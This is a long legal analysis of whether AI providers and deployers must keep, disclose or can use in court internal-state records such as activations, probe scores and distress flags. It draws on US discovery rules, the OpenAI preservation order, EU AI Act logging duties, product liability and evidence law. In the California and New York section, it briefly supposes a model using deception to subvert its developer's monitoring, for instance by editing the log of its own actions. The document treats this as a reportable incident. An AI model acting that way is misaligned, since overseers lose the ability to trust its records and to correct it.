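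The clinic has a better argument than the provider because nearly every state has a statute protecting some medical peer review. The patient's negligence claim arises under state law, so state privilege rules apply even in federal court. If the clinic's doctors met to discuss why nobody had answered the distress flag, the minutes might be protected, but the flag would not be, because it existed before the meeting and is not part of the doctors' criticism.

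### Sam Altman's "AI privilege"

In 2025, after a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, Altman publicly called for something like an "AI privilege". No American court or legislature is known to have created one. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI itself has used people's prompts and ChatGPT's answers as training data.

Such a privilege would presumably belong to the user, just as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client. It could stop a newspaper or a former spouse from obtaining someone's chats. It would also need to cover activations and feature records, because an opponent could get much of the same information from them. The provider could not use it to withhold the patient's distress score from the patient, who could waive it. It also would not cover the provider's tests of its own model.

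An AI privilege as strong as attorney-client privilege, which normally survives the client's death, might have kept the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations from the victims' families. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to make an exception for threats of violence, as some states do in their psychotherapist-patient privilege.

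## When does a lawsuit oblige a company to keep them?

Once a company reasonably expects a US lawsuit, it must keep the relevant internal-state records it already has. It does not normally have to start making new ones, so a provider that never stored activations has usually not destroyed any records, even if the activations would have been useful to the patient in the sertraline example. The federal rules on lost data are settled law, but no court is known to have applied them to internal-state records, so the conclusions about the clinic's log are inferences.

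### When the duty begins

The duty can begin before anyone files a lawsuit. In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York held that it arises when a party knows evidence is relevant to litigation, or should know that it may be relevant to future litigation. A vague awareness that somebody might sue is not enough.

Suppose the provider deletes scores after 30 days, so the patient's score from 3 November will be deleted on 3 December. If the patient's lawyer writes to the provider on 20 November, the provider must keep the score. If the letter arrives on 10 December, the score is already gone and the provider has probably broken no rule. The clinic's duty may begin earlier than the provider's. If the patient's family phones the clinic on 12 November, blames the assistant and mentions a lawyer, the clinic should expect a claim, even though the provider knows nothing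 about it.

Deleting material before a lawsuit is therefore not automatically safe. JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved* reports that OpenAI deleted two training datasets made from pirated books before the copyright litigation against it began, and said it had stopped using them. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) report that authors in the same litigation plan a separate motion over lost book data. One question for the court would be whether OpenAI expected to be sued when it deleted the datasets.

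### What the company has to keep

A company usually responds with a "litigation hold", an instruction to staff to suspend routine deletion of relevant material. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) advises companies to limit the hold to the prompts, outputs and minimal logs that relate to the dispute. Susskind's *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026) recommends that hold letters expressly mention generative AI and chat histories. If the letter mentions only chat histories, an engineer might let a table of probe scores expire, so the provider's letter should name all five kinds of record.

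For the patient's claim, a sensible hold would cover the conversation, its scores and flag, and any alerts sent to staff. It should also cover the versions of the model and the probe, because nobody can check the scores without them. Cen and colleagues warn that a company may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version responsible for the harm. The provider would not need to keep raw activations from unrelated customers.

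### Scores that last an hour

Now suppose the monitor writes each score to disk and overwrites it after an hour. It overwrites the patient's score at 10:14 the same morning, long before the lawyer's letter, so the provider has no duty to keep the score at that point.

Later scores may be relevant if the patient keeps using the assistant, or if the case concerns how the clinic usually responds to distress flags. After 20 November, the provider knows that its system will erase each one within an hour. It would probably have to change the setting for the clinic's account, which would use about 8 KB of storage per conversation, or explain why it could not.

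The nearest precedent concerns Google's internal chats, which disappeared after 24 hours unless employees turned the history on. In *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023), Judge James Donato found that Google had left this choice to individual employees after its duty to preserve evidence began, and that it intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. The jury in Epic Games' case was later allowed to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. Google had assured the court that it was taking appropriate steps to preserve evidence, without mentioning the chats. A provider that immediately told the patient's lawyers about the hourly overwriting would be in a much better position.

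### Switching the log off after a complaint

The case is harder if the provider saves scores until the lawyer's letter arrives, then turns logging off but keeps the old scores. The provider could argue that it has lost nothing, because it never stored the new scores. The patient would reply that disabling a relevant log is little different from deleting it.

*WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020) gives the patient some support. In that trade secrets case, a company began using an app with disappearing messages after a California judge had ordered it to preserve evidence. The judge imposed the most severe sanction, ending the company's defence. But the company had also destroyed emails that plainly existed, so the decision does not establish that switching off a log is enough by itself to justify that sanction.

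Even if the provider broke no rule, the timing would look bad. The patient could ask the judge to order the provider to turn logging back on, as the court did with TorrentSpy's visitor data, and could try to tell the jury that the provider had turned it off. The provider might have an innocent explanation, such as a privacy review that found no lawful ground for keeping distress scores, and documents from before the complaint would make it more credible. The provider's position would be weaker if the probe kept running and sending alerts to nurses, because the provider would still be using the information it had stopped recording.

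### Rule 37(e), step by step

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic information. If the provider ignored the letter of 20 November and the score and flag expired on 3 December, the judge would apply the rule in five steps.

1. The provider must have had a duty to keep the score, and the score must be gone. If the provider only compressed the table or moved it to slower storage, nothing is lost.
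2. The loss must result from a failure to take reasonable steps. The rule does not demand perfection, so a flooded data centre would probably excuse the provider. A deletion timer that an engineer could have stopped for one account probably would not.
3. The patient must be unable to restore or replace the score through additional discovery. If the clinic had kept a copy of the score, the inquiry would end here.
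4. If the loss harms the patient's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge could bar the provider from arguing that its system had detected no distress.
5. If the provider intended to deprive the patient of the score's use in the lawsuit, the judge may presume that the score was unfavourable to the provider. The judge may also tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against the provider.

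A patient cannot easily prove what a missing score would have shown. In *Karsch v. Blink Health* (2019), a New York federal court said it was enough for the surviving evidence to plausibly suggest that the lost material could have helped. A transcript in which the patient described feeling desperate would meet that test more easily than one containing only the question about sertraline.

To obtain the sanctions in the fifth step, the patient has to prove intent; even gross carelessness is not enough. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the appeals court in New York required only that intent be more likely than not. Judges often infer intent from circumstances. The loss looks like neglect if every customer's scores expired on schedule, but deliberate if the provider deleted the November scores for account 40718 and kept everyone else's.

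### Whether recomputing a record replaces it

If the provider still has the conversation, the model and the probe, it could offer to run them again and argue that the missing records can be replaced. No court is known to have decided whether this satisfies the third step. The answer probably depends on the kind of record and what the patient wants to prove with it.

| Lost record | How well a rerun could replace it | What might still be missing |
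|---|---|---|
| Raw activation record | Very well, apart from small rounding differences | Very little |
| Feature record | Well, with the same autoencoder and labels | Any labels that researchers have since changed |
| Probe score | Well, with the same probe | Proof that the probe ran at 09:14 |
| Generated description | Poorly, if the second model words it differently each time | The sentence that staff could have read |
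| Flag | Well, unless the score was very close to the threshold | Proof that the system raised an alert |

A recomputed score shows what the probe would have produced, but not that the probe was working that morning, and monitoring software can skip activations when it falls behind. If the patient alleges that the clinic ignored a warning, a recomputed 0.62 therefore only partly replaces the original row. A rerun may be all an expert needs if the dispute is instead about how the model represented the patient's question.

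If the provider resisted an order to recompute activations by arguing that reruns are unreliable, it could hardly claim that a rerun would replace the score it deleted.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows how broad a preservation order can be. In January 2025, the news organisations suing OpenAI complained that it was still deleting ChatGPT conversations that might reproduce their articles. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to save only the conversations that mentioned their work. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", from then until further notice.

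OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little, and that the order disregarded users' privacy. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 16 May rejected the request because OpenAI had raised no facts or law that she had not already considered. In January she had given the example of a user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. She left open whether deleted conversations differed from the rest, and told both sides to be ready to discuss it at a hearing on 27 May.

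A simple calculation shows why a difference would matter. Suppose users delete 10% of conversations, and that an article appears in 1 in 1,000 of the deleted ones but only 1 in 10,000 of the others. The true rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019

which is nearly twice the rate in the conversations that remain. Probe scores could have the opposite bias. If a provider keeps flagged conversations for two years and deletes the rest after a month, a sample of what remains would exaggerate how often the probe raises an alert.

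District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright.

The order affected many people with no connection to the lawsuit. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and answers to paying software developers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Someone who deleted a conversation about an illness could no longer assume that OpenAI would erase its copy. The order's wording made no exception for European users, although the GDPR gives them a right to erasure.

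OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October, but the company still had to keep what it had already saved under the order. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* presents the end of the order as restoring users' control over their private chats.

If a similar order required a provider to keep "all monitoring data", the burden would depend heavily on what the provider stored. At a million conversations a day, four and a half months of probe scores would take up about 1 TB, while activations from one full layer would take up about 4.5 PB. A provider that routinely stored activations for a few days would therefore have a much stronger proportionality argument against the order than one that stored only probe scores.

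### The 2026 motion for sanctions

The parties were already arguing over missing logs in January 2026, as Lidgett (2026) reports in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*. In March, Wang put off deciding on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law. On 9 July the News Plaintiffs filed a much broader motion. They allege that OpenAI:

- deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the New York Times sued in December 2023, along with nearly all logs from its service for software developers;
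- compressed tens of billions more on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable;
- went on deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, including about 5% of those chosen for the sample of 20 million;
- hid search tools from an internal project called Giraffe, and a set of 78 million conversations from which it had already removed identifying details by June 2023.

The news organisations want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduced their work. They also want the judge to tell the jury about these findings and order OpenAI to pay their costs.

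These are allegations, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind them. The complaint about compression looks weaker, since the compressed conversations still exist and OpenAI drew the sample from them. The deletions after May 2025 could be more serious. OpenAI had told the court it was taking the steps it could to comply, but at a hearing in February 2026 Wang said there was still an "ongoing issue" about whether it had.

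If OpenAI did violate the order, the news organisations could seek sanctions under Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience to court orders. Courts can impose some of these sanctions for negligence, without finding an intent to deprive. A provider that carelessly let distress scores expire would therefore run a greater risk if a judge had specifically ordered it to keep them.

The allegation about search tools also matters to the earlier dispute over users' privacy, because the court might have made a narrower order in 2025 if OpenAI could have picked out conversations that contained newspaper articles. OpenAI had said that the Giraffe tool did not do what the news organisations were asking for. That may be true, because software that checks a prepared dataset for copied passages cannot necessarily search tens of billions of compressed logs. A provider that runs a probe on every message would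 find it harder to claim that it cannot identify the conversations the probe flagged.

OpenAI opposed the motion in August. It accused the news organisations of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also said they had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine discovery practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

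No ruling on the motion appears to have been published. *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's running record of the case, listed none as of mid-October 2026. OpenAI listed none on its page about the lawsuit in late November, though that page is selective.

### When European law requires deletion

Suppose a user in Ireland asks the provider to erase a conversation and its distress score, but an American court order requires the provider to keep both. Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR removes the right to erasure as far as the provider needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, and its wording is not limited to claims in European courts. Article 9(2)(f) contains a similar exception for health data.

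The provider would still have to show that keeping this user's data is necessary for the claim. This is easy if the lawsuit is about the user's own conversation, and much harder if the user is someone unconnected to the case whose score might be useful. The American order would not be enough to justify keeping the data, because the separate exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law. Wang's point about sampling could justify keeping some deleted European conversations, but a random sample might have served that purpose while affecting far fewer people. No European court or regulator is known to have ruled on the 2025 order.

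Under Article 48, a foreign order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Other grounds for transfer remain available, including one in Article 49 for transfers that are necessary for legal claims. Article 48 probably does not apply to an order that only requires a company to keep data already in the United States. It could matter if the provider had to send scores from a server in Dublin to lawyers in New York.

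American judges take foreign law into account but do not treat it as decisive. The leading case is *Aérospatiale* (1987), which arose from the crash of a French-built aircraft in Iowa. The French manufacturers argued that the injured people had to request evidence through an international convention, and that French law made it a crime to hand it over in any other way. The US Supreme Court held that the convention was optional and that the French statute did not remove an American court's power to order production. It directed judges to consider:

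- how important the information is to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- which important national interests would suffer if the company did or did not comply.

These factors would favour keeping the distress score of an Irish patient who was suing the provider in America, but would give much less support to keeping an unrelated Irish user's score if the same question could be answered from American users' scores.

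Federal courts have often ordered production despite European privacy law. In *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), a California court ordered a cybersecurity company to produce a British employee's emails over its objection that the GDPR prohibited this. The TorrentSpy operators kept their servers in the Netherlands, but the magistrate judge was not persuaded that Dutch law prevented them from saving the data.

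A provider can reduce the conflict by asking the American court to exclude European users whose data the case does not need. It could store the remaining European users' rows separately and delete them when the hold ends. It could also replace account numbers with codes, though this would do little to protect raw activations.

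## What do AI and product liability laws require companies to log and show?

No current AI law in the EU, California or New York expressly requires a company to log a model's internal states. The EU's AI Act will require some systems to record "events" automatically, and a flag could count as an event. If a company has such records, European authorities and courts can often demand them. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court can presume that a product is defective if its maker withholds relevant evidence. The text of these laws is settled, but no court or regulator is known to have applied them to internal-state records, so the conclusions about the clinic's log are inferences.

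| Law | Must a company log internal states? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably some flags, and otherwise no | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | No, but it permits and partly encourages this | August 2025 (voluntary) |
| California's SB 53 | No, unless the company's own published framework promises it | January 2026 |
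| New York's RAISE Act | The same | January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, but missing or withheld records can hurt the defendant | Products released from 9 December 2026 |

### Which systems the AI Act's logging rules cover

The logging rules apply to two groups of high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Systems already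 on the market by the date that applies to them are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

The clinic's assistant is probably in the second group if its purpose includes advising patients about medication, because most software with a medical purpose is a regulated medical device. An assistant that only books appointments is probably not high-risk. A company cannot rely entirely on a narrow description of its product, since Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that realistic failures can also make a regulated product high-risk.

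The distress probe does not put the assistant in the first group. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and typed words are not biometric data. If patients spoke to the assistant and the probe read activations computed from their voices, the earlier date might apply.

The Act places most duties on whoever puts the system into service under its own name. This may be the clinic, if it built the assistant on a model licensed from an AI company. "Maker" here means the organisation responsible for the finished system, whether or not it developed the model.

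### Whether a probe score is an "event"

Article 12, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which it may become dangerous, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
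- helping the maker monitor it after release;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

The Act does not define "event". In ordinary language an event is something that happens, but nobody would call each of the billions of calculations a computer performs for an answer an event. The table shows how this reading applies to the clinic's log.

| Record | Is it an event? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flag that alerts a nurse | Probably | It marks a possible danger and changes what staff do |
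| Score behind that flag | Probably, as part of the same entry | Nobody can check the flag without it |
| Score below the threshold | Doubtful | Nothing happened, though a series of such scores could show that the probe had stopped working |
| Feature record or generated description | Probably not | It matters only if staff or software act on it |
| Raw activation record | Almost certainly not | It is an intermediate step in a calculation |

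A regulator would want to find cases where a distressed patient received bad advice about an antidepressant, which weakens the maker's possible objection that even the flag describes the patient's mood and not a danger from the system. The objection is stronger for a cyberattack probe that the model's developer runs under its own usage policy, because that probe has little to do with the assistant's medical purpose.

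Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A regulator might argue that this includes storing activations, because only they can explain some failures. But it would be hard to show that the maker had to store them, since an engineer can recompute them from a log with the full text and the model's version.

The Act's most specific list of log contents covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. None of these is an internal state. Article 12(3) applies the list only to biometric identification, although *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, presents it as a minimum for all high-risk systems.

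Engineers have also interpreted the article as mainly about a system's inputs and outputs. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each model run, with accompanying details, so that a company can find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, companies typically log inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that this is not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion between people and AI about who is responsible for what. For the clinic, the most important missing entry might be whether a nurse opened the alert.

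### How long the log must last

Article 19 requires the maker to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, so if the scores stay in the clinic's cloud account, the clinic must keep them. If the rules had already applied to the conversation of 3 November 2026, whoever controlled the flag would have needed to keep it until at least 3 May 2027. Deleting flags after 30 days, or overwriting them every hour, would break the rule.

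Because raw activations take up so much more space than scores, their legal classification matters far more to a company's budget.

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's storage limit might shorten the period for a sensitive record, but a company could not easily use it to justify deleting every flag at once, because the AI Act is itself a reason to keep them.

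Article 18 requires the maker to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after release, including dated and signed test reports and test logs. This file could include results from any probe tests engineers ran on the assistant before release, but it would not normally include a patient's distress score.

Under Article 72, the maker must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. Probe scores would be useful for this, but the maker can use other data instead, such as complaints or samples of conversations.

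### What European authorities can ask for

If a national authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the maker of a high-risk system to hand over the automatically generated logs under the maker's control. If the maker stored more than Article 12 requires, the authority could still seek the extra records under its general powers to obtain data relevant to a product's safety.

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, full access to documentation and to training and testing data, including remotely where appropriate. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. The article does not mention activations. An authority that wanted them could ask the maker to run a test, and would probably have to explain why the text and scores were not enough.

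The European Commission has separate powers over developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools". This phrase is broad enough to cover an inspection where experts compute new activations. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments also expand the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

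These powers belong to public authorities, which must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. The patient cannot use these powers to obtain the log and would have to rely on data protection rights or a lawsuit.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones (Hill 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Developers of the most advanced models can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions activations by name, which the Act does not.

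The Code refers to activations in its rules on testing. Companies that sign it must give the teams that evaluate their models adequate access, including access to activations "as appropriate", and must give independent outside evaluators the same. Providing access does not require storing the activations, since an evaluator can compute them, run a probe on them and delete them. The company then has to document only the test and its result.

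The Code restricts logging in one situation, by barring companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without express permission. A company would probably break this commitment if its usual probes scored those conversations and saved the results.

The Code gives examples of monitoring after release that companies must take into account, though they don't have to adopt all of them. These include privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, and monitoring parts of a model that outsiders cannot see, "e.g. hidden chains-of-thought". Activations fit the second example well, so the Code clearly permits companies to monitor them.

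The Code's best argument for saving scores in advance is in its recitals. Information about the causes of a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of it, so companies have to track and document relevant information beforehand.

If the model's advice seriously harmed a patient's health, the company would have to send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, or within 10 days if the patient died. It would have to send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and any safety measures that failed, and describe related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. An unanswered distress flag would plausibly belong in the account of events. But the company reports only what it knows, so it would not have to create a substitute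 for a flag it never saved.

The Code requires companies to keep incident documentation for at least five years. A flag included in that documentation would be kept much longer than one in an ordinary log. Companies must also keep descriptions of evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model's release. This requirement would cover an explanation of how a safety probe works, but not the scores it gives to individual users.

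### California and New York

California and New York regulate the largest AI developers, but their laws concern disasters more than individual injuries. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the bill, a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The patient's illness falls far below that threshold. New York's law uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

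Internal-state records matter most for reportable incidents that involve deception by the model. Both states require a developer to report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. For example, a "deception" feature might be unusually active while a model edits the log that records its actions. That reading alone would not establish an incident, since such a feature can also respond to fiction, but it would help explain the edit.

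California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough facts to reasonably believe so. It is unclear whether a developer has "learned" something from an alert that its software stored but no employee read. Both states allow only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

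A report must give the date, a short description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state requires the developer to attach activations or scores. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so a journalist cannot get them from the state through a records request. That exemption does not make the developer's own logs privileged in a lawsuit, and New York's law expressly preserves other legal rights and remedies.

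New York originally planned to require much more detailed records of testing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, where reasonably possible, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Records for a model in use from January 2027 to January 2029 would have been kept until January 2034. If a safety test relied on a probe, the developer would presumably have had to record which probe and threshold it used.

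New York's amended law replaced that duty with a requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments, as in California. Developers may remove trade secrets and some other information from what they publish. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but these may contain much less than the test data behind them. The New York law also gives a new state office the power to make rules, so more detailed requirements could follow.

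Both laws can still require logging indirectly, because large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer's framework promises to save all alerts from its deception probe for a year, failing to do so could break state law. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private individuals cannot sue under the New York law.

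### The federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would regulate advanced AI, but none is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version, reporting duties would begin as soon as a developer's training passed a computing threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets that threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

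Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes the bill's later revision and the other two proposals. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these descriptions mentions a duty to log internal states. Evaluators inside a company could still ask to see whatever it records, and their presence might give the company a practical reason to record more.

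### When a European court can order disclosure

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by defective products without proving that anyone was careless. It expressly treats software as a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so withdrawal symptoms from stopping sertraline abruptly could qualify.

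The directive applies to products released after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which left products released on that day outside both the old and new rules, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. A claim about the conversation of 3 November 2026 would fall under the old directive, which has no comparable disclosure rule. The new directive would apply if the clinic bought an assistant released in March 2027 and the same conversation took place that November.

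The patient would sue the assistant's maker, and perhaps also the model's developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. A clinic that only bought the assistant is not liable under the directive, though national negligence law may apply. A clinic that built the assistant for its own use could count as the manufacturer.

Under Article 9, disclosure works as follows.

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The transcript and a medical report might be enough.
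2. The court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal".
3. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It has to consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties, who would include other patients in the log.
4. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate.

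The patient's own score and flag should pass this test easily. The fourth step could require the maker to explain the 0.62 score, and could prevent it from answering an evidence request with a file of several million unexplained numbers.

The second step could be a problem if two companies hold the records. If the scores exist only in the clinic's account and the patient has sued only the maker, the maker may argue that the scores are not at its disposal. National rules, which the directive leaves in place, determine whether the patient can then get the scores from the clinic.

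Under the directive's recitals, evidence can include documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying existing evidence. A table of the patient's scores, extracted from a database, fits this description. Rerunning the old model to produce activations that nobody saved goes beyond extracting existing data, and a court might not consider it compilation.

### What happens to a company that kept no records

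A patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Article 10 lets the court presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. If a company has no records, the result depends on why it has none.

| What happened to the scores | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The maker has them and refuses to disclose them | The court presumes that the assistant was defective |
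| The maker never saved them, and no law required it to | No presumption for non-disclosure, because there was nothing to disclose |
| EU law required the assistant to have a logging function and it had none | Probably a presumption of defect for breaking safety rules |
| The maker deleted them on schedule before it expected a claim | Probably no presumption, unless national evidence law provides one |

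The third row connects the directive to the AI Act. Article 10 of the directive also presumes a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to protect against the kind of harm the patient suffered. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required means of logging its operation. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a court could presume that a medical assistant is defective because it cannot record its own alerts. This presumption would not cover a failure to record activations, since Article 12 almost certainly doesn't require recording them.

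The case is less clear if the assistant had a proper logging function but the maker deleted the flags after 30 days. The six-month rule is a duty on the company rather than a requirement for the product, so breaking it does not obviously make the assistant unsafe. The directive has no general duty to preserve evidence like the American one, and the consequences of deleting it would depend mainly on national law.

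Even if the maker lawfully kept no records, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both under Article 10(4) if the patient shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity. A lack of records of an AI assistant's operation could well cause such difficulty. The patient would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as repeated tests in which the same assistant gave the same dangerous advice.

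The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, but missing records make this harder. Suppose the distress probe alerted a nurse at 09:14 and the nurse ignored the alert. A saved flag would help the maker show that its alert system had worked. Without one, the maker would have to rely on the clinic's records or the nurse's memory.

A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. It cannot rely on its own failure to look. If other companies' probes could detect the problem, the maker's lack of a probe would not show that the problem was undiscoverable. Some countries may not allow this defence at all.

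The time limits for suing are also much longer than most logs are kept. The patient has three years to sue from when they learned, or should reasonably have learned, of the injury, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. For an assistant released in March 2027, a claim could arrive in early 2037, long after a score kept for six months had been deleted. The GDPR would make it difficult to keep every patient's scores for a decade in case one of them sues, so a maker might keep only those connected with complaints or incidents.

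Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they could not create a presumption that contradicts national law.

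## Would a court admit them, and what would they prove?

A US federal court would probably admit the distress score and flag in the sertraline example as evidence that the clinic had received a warning. It would be less willing to accept them as proof that the patient was distressed, and the generated description would face the most objections. These conclusions are inferences from the Federal Rules of Evidence, which are settled law but which no court appears to have applied to internal-state records.

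Much depends on what a party wants to prove with the record.

| Fact to prove | Example | What the party has to show |
|---|---|---|
| What the model computed | The probe produced a score of 0.62 at 09:14 | The log is accurate |
| What the user felt or intended | The patient was distressed, or planned to hide the decision from the doctor | The log is accurate, and the reading describes the patient correctly |
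| What the company knew | The clinic had a warning and ignored it | The log is accurate, and the warning reached somebody or should have |

Logged internal states are usually easiest to use as evidence of what the company knew, because even a mistaken warning can give the company a reason to investigate.

### Relevance and unfair prejudice

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. In a claim about an ignored warning, a single flag easily meets this test.

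Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. A judge could exclude the generated description on this ground, because jurors might mistake the sentence about not telling the doctor for the patient's own thoughts. The transcript already shows what the patient wrote, so the description adds little beyond the part that may be invented.

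A judge can also admit a record for only one purpose. Under Rule 105, the judge could tell jurors to treat the flag as evidence that the clinic received an alert, but not as evidence of the patient's mood. Jurors may not be able to follow such an instruction.

### Showing that the log is genuine

The patient also has to show that the row is what it appears to be. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the record genuine. For computer output, the patient can meet this requirement under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process that generated it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify this in writing, so an engineer may not have to testify.

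An "accurate" probe result could be one that the software saved correctly or one that correctly measured distress. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses a record's authenticity with its reliability. A certificate for the clinic's log would probably establish that version 3 of the probe produced 0.62, but the clinic could still object that this number does not measure distress.

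### Whether a machine can produce hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that it is true. The rules generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts, so a number calculated by software is normally not hearsay.

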